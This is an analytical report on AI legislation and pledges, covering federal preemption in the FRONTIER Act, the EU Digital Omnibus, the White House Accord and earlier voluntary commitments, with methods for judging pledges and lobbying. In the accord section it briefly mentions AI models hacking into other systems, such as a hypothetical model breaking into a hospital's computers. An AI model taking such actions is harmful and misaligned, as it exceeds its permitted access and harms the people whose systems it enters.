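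As a single bill, the draft would have needed review by as many as eight committees, so its sponsors divided it into smaller bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Obernolte spoke in September of recombining them for a vote in December. Dividing a bill lets specialists examine each part but makes the parts harder to follow. If leaders recombine them, an analyst has to compare the new package with every committee's version, because a clause that one committee removed could return.

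### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. This is narrower than the June freeze. The California law on training data would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. But section 9 has no end date, so it would block states until Congress changed the law. News reports continued to describe a three-year limit, including *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), which covers a panel where Fiefia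 objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The word "new" is unclear, because a state could argue that its existing duties are not new, or that a duty matching the federal one adds nothing new. But "enforce" suggests that the clause also covers laws already in force, and the sponsors intend it to. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

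Four savings clauses in section 9(c) preserve some state powers:

| Subject | What a state could still do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| General laws | Apply its fraud or negligence law to an AI company | The law must not target AI developers |
| Use and deployment | Restrict how banks or employers use AI | No substantive duties on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release |
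| Minors | Require age checks or parental controls | The law must specifically concern harm to minors from the use of AI |
| State purchases | Set conditions for the AI systems that state agencies buy or use | None in the clause |

The limit on the second clause matters most. A state could forbid hospitals to use an untested diagnostic model, but if the state required the developer to test the model before release, the developer could argue that section 9 blocks the rule. The official summary mentions the power to regulate use and deployment but leaves out this limit.

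The definitions create a more serious problem. The bill's own duties apply to frontier developers, those who have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but section 9 defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. This may make little difference for audits and disclosures, because those parts of section 9 concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines only for frontier models. The part on incident reports has no such limit and covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state might therefore be unable to require a small developer to report the theft of a dangerous model, even though the federal act would not require a report either. A court could avoid this result by relying on the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", but it might not.

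Some companies could also lose a duty they now have because the state and federal thresholds differ. The federal duty to publish a safety framework applies to a developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development in that period. SB 53 requires it to publish a framework, but the federal act would not, and section 9(b) would probably stop California from requiring one. The federal test is better at catching well-funded start-ups. A start-up that has earned $60 million and spent $2 billion, for example, would have a federal duty but no state one.

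The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the department could not extend the act to cover them. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. But another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and the drafters did not repeat the words about foundation models there, so a company could argue that a rival's downloadable model has already made the help public.

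Section 8 of the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. But no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer because of such a risk in any other way. Someone checking how the bill affects state powers could easily miss this limit on federal powers.

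For the largest companies, the bill would be stricter than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Developers above the $1 billion threshold would need an independent audit every year, which neither state requires, and those that had also earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The theft of a model's weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody had been hurt. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for violating an emergency order. Compared with current state law, the bill would increase protection at the largest companies but might reduce it at some smaller ones. Section 9(b) becomes harder to justify the further it reaches beyond the companies that the federal duties cover.

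### The proposed floor and the next Congress

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a new summary in which section 9(b) becomes floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. Ten days later, her office had not released the full text. Under floor preemption, California's stricter rule would still apply to the company with $600 million in revenue.

The new text will have to specify how to compare two laws. Suppose the federal act requires a report within 72 hours of any theft of model weights, while a state requires one within 24 hours but only if somebody is hurt. The state's deadline is shorter, but its rule covers fewer cases. Both duties may apply if judges compare individual requirements, but the state might lose its shorter deadline if they compare whole laws. It also matters whether a court or a federal agency makes the comparison, because an agency's view could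 change with each administration.

The bill will probably have to be reintroduced. By September, the House had only referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to enact a floor that Trump opposed.

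Trump and the new majorities can therefore block each other. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for frontier safety rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Underdal's law suggests that this division favours a modest act, or a bundle that gives each side something it wants. The division also leaves existing state laws in force for now, which improves the bargaining position of those who want a floor.

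### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a separate version for each state. The strictest large state may therefore in effect set the rule for people who cannot vote there. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and a federal agency can see classified intelligence, hire scarce specialists and negotiate with other countries more easily than fifty states can. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government.

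Different rules can also conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, cited laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Extra caution does not let a company obey both. He argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the June draft, warned that fifty different laws could make the country fall behind China.

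Schruers's association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this, about 94%, is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate therefore reflects predicted growth more than the cost of complying with different laws. The count of 131 covers every kind of AI law, whereas section 9 targets a few laws on frontier safety, and the California and New York laws are already much alike.

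These arguments support a single national duty, but not cancelling a state duty without a federal replacement. Butler accepts that federal law could provide consistency and argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, states would have less reason to add their own, and courts could still set aside a state rule that made it impossible to obey the federal one. A federal minimum would leave companies with more variation between states than Schruers wants, but less than they face today if the federal standard is high.

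### An antitrust exemption in the defence bill

An exemption can also be a safety measure. Gold reported in September 2026 that senators had earlier that year secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for a waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion.

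Suppose two companies would each lose $50 million by delaying a release for two months of safety tests. If only one delays, it loses another $400 million in sales to its rival. Each might accept the smaller loss if the other did the same, but neither wants to delay alone. An agreement would solve this, but rivals who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. Even if a court would eventually accept the agreement, the companies' lawyers may advise against it.

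The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for a limited exemption. It lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and the June 2026 draft would have extended it through fiscal 2035. But sharing this information is very different from jointly deciding when to release a product.

Rivals could use safety as a reason to protect their profits. If companies with 10 million subscribers at $20 a month agreed to hold back a cheaper model that would have cut the price to $15, a six-month delay would cost those subscribers $300 million:

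10 million × $5 × 6 = $300 million

They could also agree on a testing standard that only the largest firms can afford. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies are similarly concerned that a waiver would strengthen the industry's largest firms.

An analyst should therefore check which activities the exemption covers and whether the government can see and stop an agreement. An exemption for exchanging test results and warnings is fairly easy to defend. An exemption for joint delays needs more safeguards, such as a time limit and a requirement to show which test or repair the delay is for. The exemption should not cover agreements on prices, wages or dividing up customers, because these have nothing to do with safety. The defence bill is a poor place to settle these questions because the committees that usually write it specialize in the armed forces rather than competition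 law.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act that did openly what American riders had tried to do inside other bills. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties' original start date.

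| Duty | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New duty |

The Commission also proposed several smaller changes. Makers of generative AI already on the market would get six more months to mark its output as artificial. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, and governments would instead encourage them to do so. Somewhat larger firms would get the lighter paperwork meant for small ones. These details can change in negotiations between the Parliament and the governments, so an analyst should check each against the text in the EU's Official Journal.

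The case for delay was strong. The standards explaining how to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties were late, and without them a company could spend heavily on compliance and then have to start again. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Manufacturers also complained that the Act made them prove the safety of products already covered by detailed safety laws, which is a fair objection if the two assessments are equivalent.

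Critics such as European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, saw the wider package as a rollback of fundamental rights. The delay can also exempt some systems permanently, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. The Commission proposed moving this cut-off date with the start date. If companies launch 100 such systems a month, a 16-month delay adds 1,600 that may never have to comply.

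The reason for the delay justifies waiting only until standards are ready and there has been some time to apply them. The Commission's proposal reflected this by letting the duties start earlier if the standards were ready early. If the standards are ready early but the duties still start on the dates in the table, that reason does not justify the extra months. The new bans protect people from a different harm, so they do not replace the protections job applicants lose in the meantime.

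Finding industrial exemptions requires searching beyond the omnibus. An annex to the AI Act lists product-safety laws in two sections. AI in products under the first section must meet the act's high-risk duties directly, while AI in products under the second is exempt from nearly all of them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from the first section to the second in a separate bill on medical devices.

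### When riders fail

Riders seem easier to defeat when opponents discover them early. The 2025 moratorium passed the House while at least one member who would have opposed it didn't know it was in the bill. By the time the Senate voted, state officials and consumer groups had spent weeks campaigning against it. Opponents learned of the defence-bill plan even earlier, while Republican leaders were still considering whether to add the text and could drop it without a vote.

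The separate vote was decisive in the Senate because it let senators reject the moratorium and keep the budget bill. Republicans held the Senate and could have kept the moratorium without any Democratic votes, but some of them opposed it, so its supporters risked losing. Blackburn's objection therefore mattered more than that of a Democrat who would have opposed the whole bill anyway.

None of this stops a provision that most legislators want. The Digital Omnibus took effect even though it had been public for eight months, its critics were well organized, and the Parliament voted on it openly. The evidence from failed riders is also limited, because the two American attempts concerned nearly the same proposal in the same Congress, and the well-known failures don't include riders that nobody noticed.

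Supporters of a defeated rider may also try another route, as happened with the executive order. When a provision is dropped from one bill, analysts should search for its main phrases in the next budget or defence bill, in agency proposals and in the conditions on federal grants. Safety advocates can use must-pass bills too. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, members of both parties were pressing to include stricter controls on AI chip exports in the year-end defence bill.

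## Testing the wording and the record of joint pledges and treaties

An exemption in a statute narrows a duty that a court can enforce, but a joint pledge may contain no enforceable duty. An analyst can test what a pledge's wording obliges each signatory to do and whether the signatories did it. A company that breaks a precise promise to publish a report by March may still do more for safety than one that keeps an easy promise to "take safety seriously".

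To test the wording, an analyst works out how little a signatory could do, and how late, while still truthfully claiming to have kept its promise. To test the record, the analyst lists the evidence that each promise should have produced by a certain date, such as a published report or a named auditor, and looks for it. A company that has published nothing may have kept its promise in private, so missing evidence proves a breach only if the promise was to publish.

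### What the White House Accord obliges companies to do

Trump published the White House Accord on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino reports that it has two pages, one of them for signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #83* that the "super intelligence" in the accord's title refers broadly to AI. Some summaries make the accord sound stricter than it is, so it is better to judge it from the original wording. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* says the accord "mandates" four layers of control, although the sentences it quotes are softer.

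The table sets each layer beside the least that a reluctant company could do and still claim to have kept its word.

| Layer | What each company should do | The least it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and ensure that they do not hack into systems | Keep its existing monitoring and use its own definition of alignment |
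| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Give the job to an existing team |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls operate as intended | Pay for one limited review and keep the result secret |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Add the reports to the work of an existing independent committee |

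The wording on hacking is the easiest to test, because the victim of a break-in may discover it. Mascellino links this wording to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed. But a company whose model broke into a hospital's computers could still reply that it had promised controls and that they had failed.

The phrase "as intended" makes the outside audit weaker than it looks. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop 60% of requests for help with weapons. If the filter stops 60%, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended, without anyone having to judge whether 60% is enough.

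The signatories wrote that they "believe each company *should*" implement the four layers. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a pledge worded that way. He finds the firmer "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

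But Martin does not address the accord's final sentence, in which the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. This is a promise, and it is the best evidence against a company that later claims it had only expressed an opinion.

The promise has no date, however, so a company that hired its first auditor in 2029 could say that it had always intended to. By contrast, Business Standard reports that on the day of the signing, Trump gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", the new name for AI.

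National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists other gaps. The text has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or whether to publish audit results. It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

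Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord's opening sentences describe what "every company" should do, but companies that did not sign have not promised to do it.

How the accord is judged depends on what it is compared with. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for regulation of all American frontier developers, with outside audits and evaluators permanently embedded in each company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports AI critic Gary Marcus's complaint that the accord doesn't mention slowing down. Compared with Amodei's proposal, the accord replaces a permanent evaluator with an auditor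 who might visit only once. But it doesn't cancel what either company had promised separately, and it is an improvement for any signatory that had promised nothing similar.

### The test for foreign-investment agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies for threats to national security. It can allow a risky deal if the companies sign an agreement to reduce the risk. By law, that agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

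An agreement is effective if full compliance would reduce the risk. It is verifiable if someone can establish whether a company has complied, and monitorable if someone can keep checking. It is enforceable if a breach has consequences. In 2024, for example, CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against the telephone company T-Mobile for breaching a 2018 agreement. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not promptly reported some of that access.

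The accord might be effective, since a competent auditor with full access could find dangerous faults. But customers and officials cannot verify compliance if the audit reports stay secret, and no agency receives regular information to monitor it. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

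This comparison is a little unfair to the accord. A company signs a CFIUS agreement because the president could otherwise block its deal, but the White House had no similar power to make AI companies accept audits. The accord's failure on this test shows that it cannot replace a law. A voluntary pledge could still help if companies wanted to take precautions and needed some assurance that their rivals would too.

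Martin doubts that companies are motivated enough to move money from capability to safety. He argues that they have a business reason to do so only if extra spending on safety would bring in at least as much money as the same amount put into capability. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 even though its revenue grew by more than 1,000%, and a company in that position is under pressure to keep selling better models. Anthropic's later decision to delay a model for six weeks suggests that a company can resist this pressure for a while, but the accord did not require the delay.

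Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, called the accord "a significant positive step" and a starting point for standards across the industry, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also regards it as a positive step in many ways, but finds that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

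There is a reasonable argument for starting this way. Banks and other regulated industries already use outside audits and board committees, and National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. Congress could later add standards for auditors without redesigning the system. The accord itself says that "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law.

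The word "may" leaves the companies free to oppose such a law when someone proposes it. The claim that the accord is a starting point is therefore a prediction, and it is easy to check. Within a year, each signatory could name its auditor, describe what the auditor was allowed to see and identify the directors on its committee, all without revealing anything useful to an attacker. If the companies have not done this by then, the claim will be hard to believe.

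### Whether a broken pledge is deception

A pledge with no penalties of its own may still have legal force through consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices in the United States. Under the Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do.

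The commission has used this power against companies that misrepresented their membership in a voluntary scheme. The Safe Harbor framework let American companies move personal data out of Europe if they certified that they followed certain privacy principles. In January 2014, twelve companies settled charges that they had claimed their certification was current when it had lapsed. Although no law required companies to join, they could not legally mislead customers about their membership.

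The strength of a case under the accord would depend on what the company had said. Suppose a company advertises that an independent auditor has approved its controls, but the auditor never had access to them. The commission would have a strong case, because this is a false statement of fact that would matter to a bank choosing an AI supplier. If a company had simply not hired an auditor yet, the commission would have to argue that "committed to doing this" implied a reasonable date. The company would point to the lack of a deadline and to the words "believe" and "should".

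A company that openly withdrew from the accord would be even harder to pursue, because withdrawing does not prove that the original promise was a lie. Customers who relied on the promise when they signed long contracts might have a better argument than the general public.

The remedies are also limited. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It normally obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the commission's main way of obtaining refunds directly from federal courts. Private citizens can't sue under the act, although many states have their own consumer laws. Deception law therefore encourages companies to be accurate about what they have done but also, perversely, to keep their next pledge vague.

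### What companies did after the 2023 White House pledge

The Biden administration announced an earlier set of voluntary commitments in July 2023 from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Martin considers the 2026 accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

The sixteen companies made eight commitments. They would test models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would also help people recognize AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and build AI to help with society's greatest challenges. The last commitment is almost impossible to break. The commitment to report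 publicly is the easiest to check, and the accord has no equivalent to it.

Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still comply with the text. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, a clearer endpoint than most pledges have.

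Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

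These figures imply that the other five companies averaged about 54% on weight security:

(16 × 17%) ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

The low average therefore mostly reflects companies that disclosed nothing that earned credit, rather than sixteen companies that each disclosed a little.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have good reasons to hide the details of their security and the study could credit only what they disclosed. But a company can reveal that an outside firm has tested its defences without explaining how to get past those defences. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

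The scores have other limits. A company that writes a lot about its work tends to score higher than an equally careful one that writes little. Some signatories mainly build products on other companies' models, so they have less to test or protect. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the company signed the pledge. Measuring the pledge's effect would require knowing what each company would have done without it.

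The pledge has also become harder to track. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, so one of the seven original signatories largely stopped doing the work its promises covered. A year later, the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed a page about the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. It would have been wrong to conclude from the missing page that Anthropic had dropped the commitments, but the removal shows that the public record of a voluntary promise can easily disappear.

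### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

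On paper this is much stronger than the accord, because it has a date, a document that anyone can look for and a promise to stop, but it also contains exemptions. Companies set their own thresholds. They can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company judges that proportion itself. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

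The deadline had some effect. Several companies that had no framework before the summit, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published one in time for Paris. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, which covered future models that it was not yet developing, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date and published the framework in August 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories.

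The rubric has 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. It covers how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify how much risk was acceptable or specify which capabilities would make the company pause.

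These scores are not rates of compliance, because the rubric's criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. A framework could meet the pledge's wording and still score 20%. The rubric also measures documents, whereas the one for the 2023 pledge measured disclosed conduct, so a company could score well with a framework it ignores. The missing pause thresholds are still a serious gap, because without them nobody can tell when the promise to stop would apply.

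Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report for several weeks, explaining that the release was "experimental". In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The "experimental" label was no reason to make the public wait for information about the model's risks, because people could use it just as they would use a finished one. Google could still argue that the pledge set no deadline for such reports.

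Companies can also revise their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it replaced its promise to pause with one that depends on its rivals. This change is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul pledge, but it may comply with the wording, because each company sets the threshold at which it promises to stop.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but its wording can leave them as much freedom as a pledge would. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The convention requires AI to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Israel, Norway and five smaller European states signed on the first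 day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025.

A signature is mostly a statement of intent. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have ratified. A long list of signatories can therefore overstate how many governments have accepted its duties.

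The convention treats public bodies more strictly than companies. Its principles apply directly to governments and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private companies, a state must "address" the risks in a manner consistent with the convention's purpose. The state may do this by applying the convention's duties to those companies, or by taking "other appropriate measures" and declaring which ones. If one state fines employers for using discriminatory hiring software and another publishes guidance on it, both could claim to comply.

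States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state can therefore exempt a security agency's use of a facial recognition system to look for spies, even though the convention would cover a police force that bought the same system.

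The convention forbids almost every reservation, but the negotiators had already put the flexibility into the article on scope, so an analyst who looked only for reservations would miss it. The private-sector option is the hardest to justify as tailoring, since companies build most advanced AI. Its best defence is that it allows states with very different legal systems to sign, and a treaty that covers only governments is still worth something if it covers many of them.

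The convention has stronger monitoring than the accord. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that, and must have independent bodies to oversee compliance at home. But the conference cannot fine anyone, and the main pressure on a state that chooses weak measures is having to describe them to the other parties.

### What happened in the chemical industry

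AI pledges are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on harm. Chemical industry pledges have a much longer record. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme. The American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. Members promised to follow principles and codes on pollution, accidents and other dangers, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that did not.

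King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. They compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production, because large factories emit more. For example, a factory that emitted 120 tonnes when one of its kind would normally emit 100 counted as dirtier than expected.

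Research found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. The first result suggests that companies may join a programme to protect their reputation. The second is stronger evidence against the programme, because dirty companies often have cheap improvements available and might be expected to catch up.

The study can't fully separate the programme's effect from other differences between the two groups. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants, using data up to 2001. It estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership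 reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds.

One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and embarrasses the whole industry, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If the same applies to AI, the accord may do most to prevent incidents that are costly and embarrassing for the developer, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. It would do less to prevent harms that are spread thinly or hard to trace. This is only an analogy, and AI companies may respond differently. The trade association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, so the results up to 2001 are weak evidence of how the programme worked later.

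The research was possible only because federal law made members and non-members report their emissions in the same way. AI has no comparable database, and even the standard may be secret. The US testing framework of August 2026, for example, is unpublished. Withholding test questions can be justified when they would help an attacker or let a company train its model to pass. But if what the tests cover and the pass marks are also secret, outsiders who learn that a model has passed cannot tell whether the test was demanding or whether it was made easier the following year.

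## Finding out who asked for an exemption

An analyst can know exactly how a clause changed without knowing who wanted the change. Identifying that party lets legislators ask it to justify the exemption. It can also reveal that a company privately asked for weaker commitments than it publicly supports, which gives readers a reason to doubt the company's next statement.

The gap between public and private positions usually takes one of these forms:

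- Public opposition with private insertion: a party opposes a law, or an exemption, while privately getting the exemption into the text.
- Public support with private weakening: a party endorses regulation while asking officials for lighter duties.
- Lobbying through an association: a trade group makes the request, so no single member has to.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that argued for a single national AI rule, has also lobbied in the states. Broadband Breakfast reports that it opposed a broad Connecticut AI law at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. The request shows what the association wanted, but not which members wanted it most. A member could truthfully say it had never asked for a veto. Membership alone is weak evidence against a company, because associations often take positions that some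 members dislike.

Many companies fit none of these patterns because they ask for the same thing in public and in private. That is ordinary lobbying, and it can improve a law when the company knows something the drafters don't.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence that a party asked for a clause, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
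|---|---|---|
| The party's own draft | It proposed this clause | The draft may be an opening bid, or an official may have requested it |
| Matching text in a submission | It asked for something close to the final wording | Both texts may copy an older law |
| Meeting records | It had access and raised the subject | Minutes are short, and one side usually writes them |
| Timing | The change came soon after a request | Other parties may have lobbied in the same weeks |
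| Benefit | It had a reason to ask | Companies also benefit from clauses that they never requested |

Even a party's own draft does not prove that the party caused the change, since legislators may already have wanted the same thing. Proving influence requires evidence from officials, such as an email in which one accepts the party's wording or an interview with the person who edited the text.

Benefiting from an exemption is, by itself, weak evidence of having asked for it, because an exemption usually benefits many parties. Suppose an exemption helps ten companies, and there is a 60% chance that exactly one of them asked for it and a 40% chance that legislators thought of it themselves. With no other evidence, the chance that a particular company asked for it is only 6%.

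The analyst then finds that one of the ten had sent the committee nearly identical wording. If the true source would leave such a letter half the time, and any other company would send similar wording one time in fifty, the chance that this company was the source rises to 61%:

(0.06 × 0.50) ÷ (0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.02) ≈ 0.61

A record of a meeting would be much less informative. If the company that asked for the exemption had an 80% chance of having a recorded meeting, and other companies had a 40% chance, finding a record of a meeting with a company would raise the probability that it was the source only from 6% to 11%.

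Legislators may also write an exemption because they expect that a powerful company would object if they left it out. The company then gets what it wants without asking, so even a complete archive would contain no request from it.

### Philip Morris and the American tobacco law

Tobacco is a good test of this ranking because legal settlements in the 1990s forced American cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal files. In 1995 Philip Morris joined its rivals in suing to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes. By 2000 it was calling on Congress to give the agency that power.

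In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched the files for the company's reasons for supporting regulation. They found that its support was part of a wider effort to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company also hoped regulation would improve its position in lawsuits, and wanted the public to see smoking as a risky choice by informed adults.

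This is strong evidence of motive because it comes from the company's own papers. Philip Morris seems to have sincerely wanted a law, partly for reasons it did not publicize, and the papers do not show that it secretly opposed regulation.

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, two rivals of Philip Morris, fought the bill that became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and its rivals argued that strict limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to win over its customers. This argument is plausible, but the companies making it had their own interest in defeating the bill. McDaniel and Malone emphasize reputation and litigation, so their study gives the argument little direct support.

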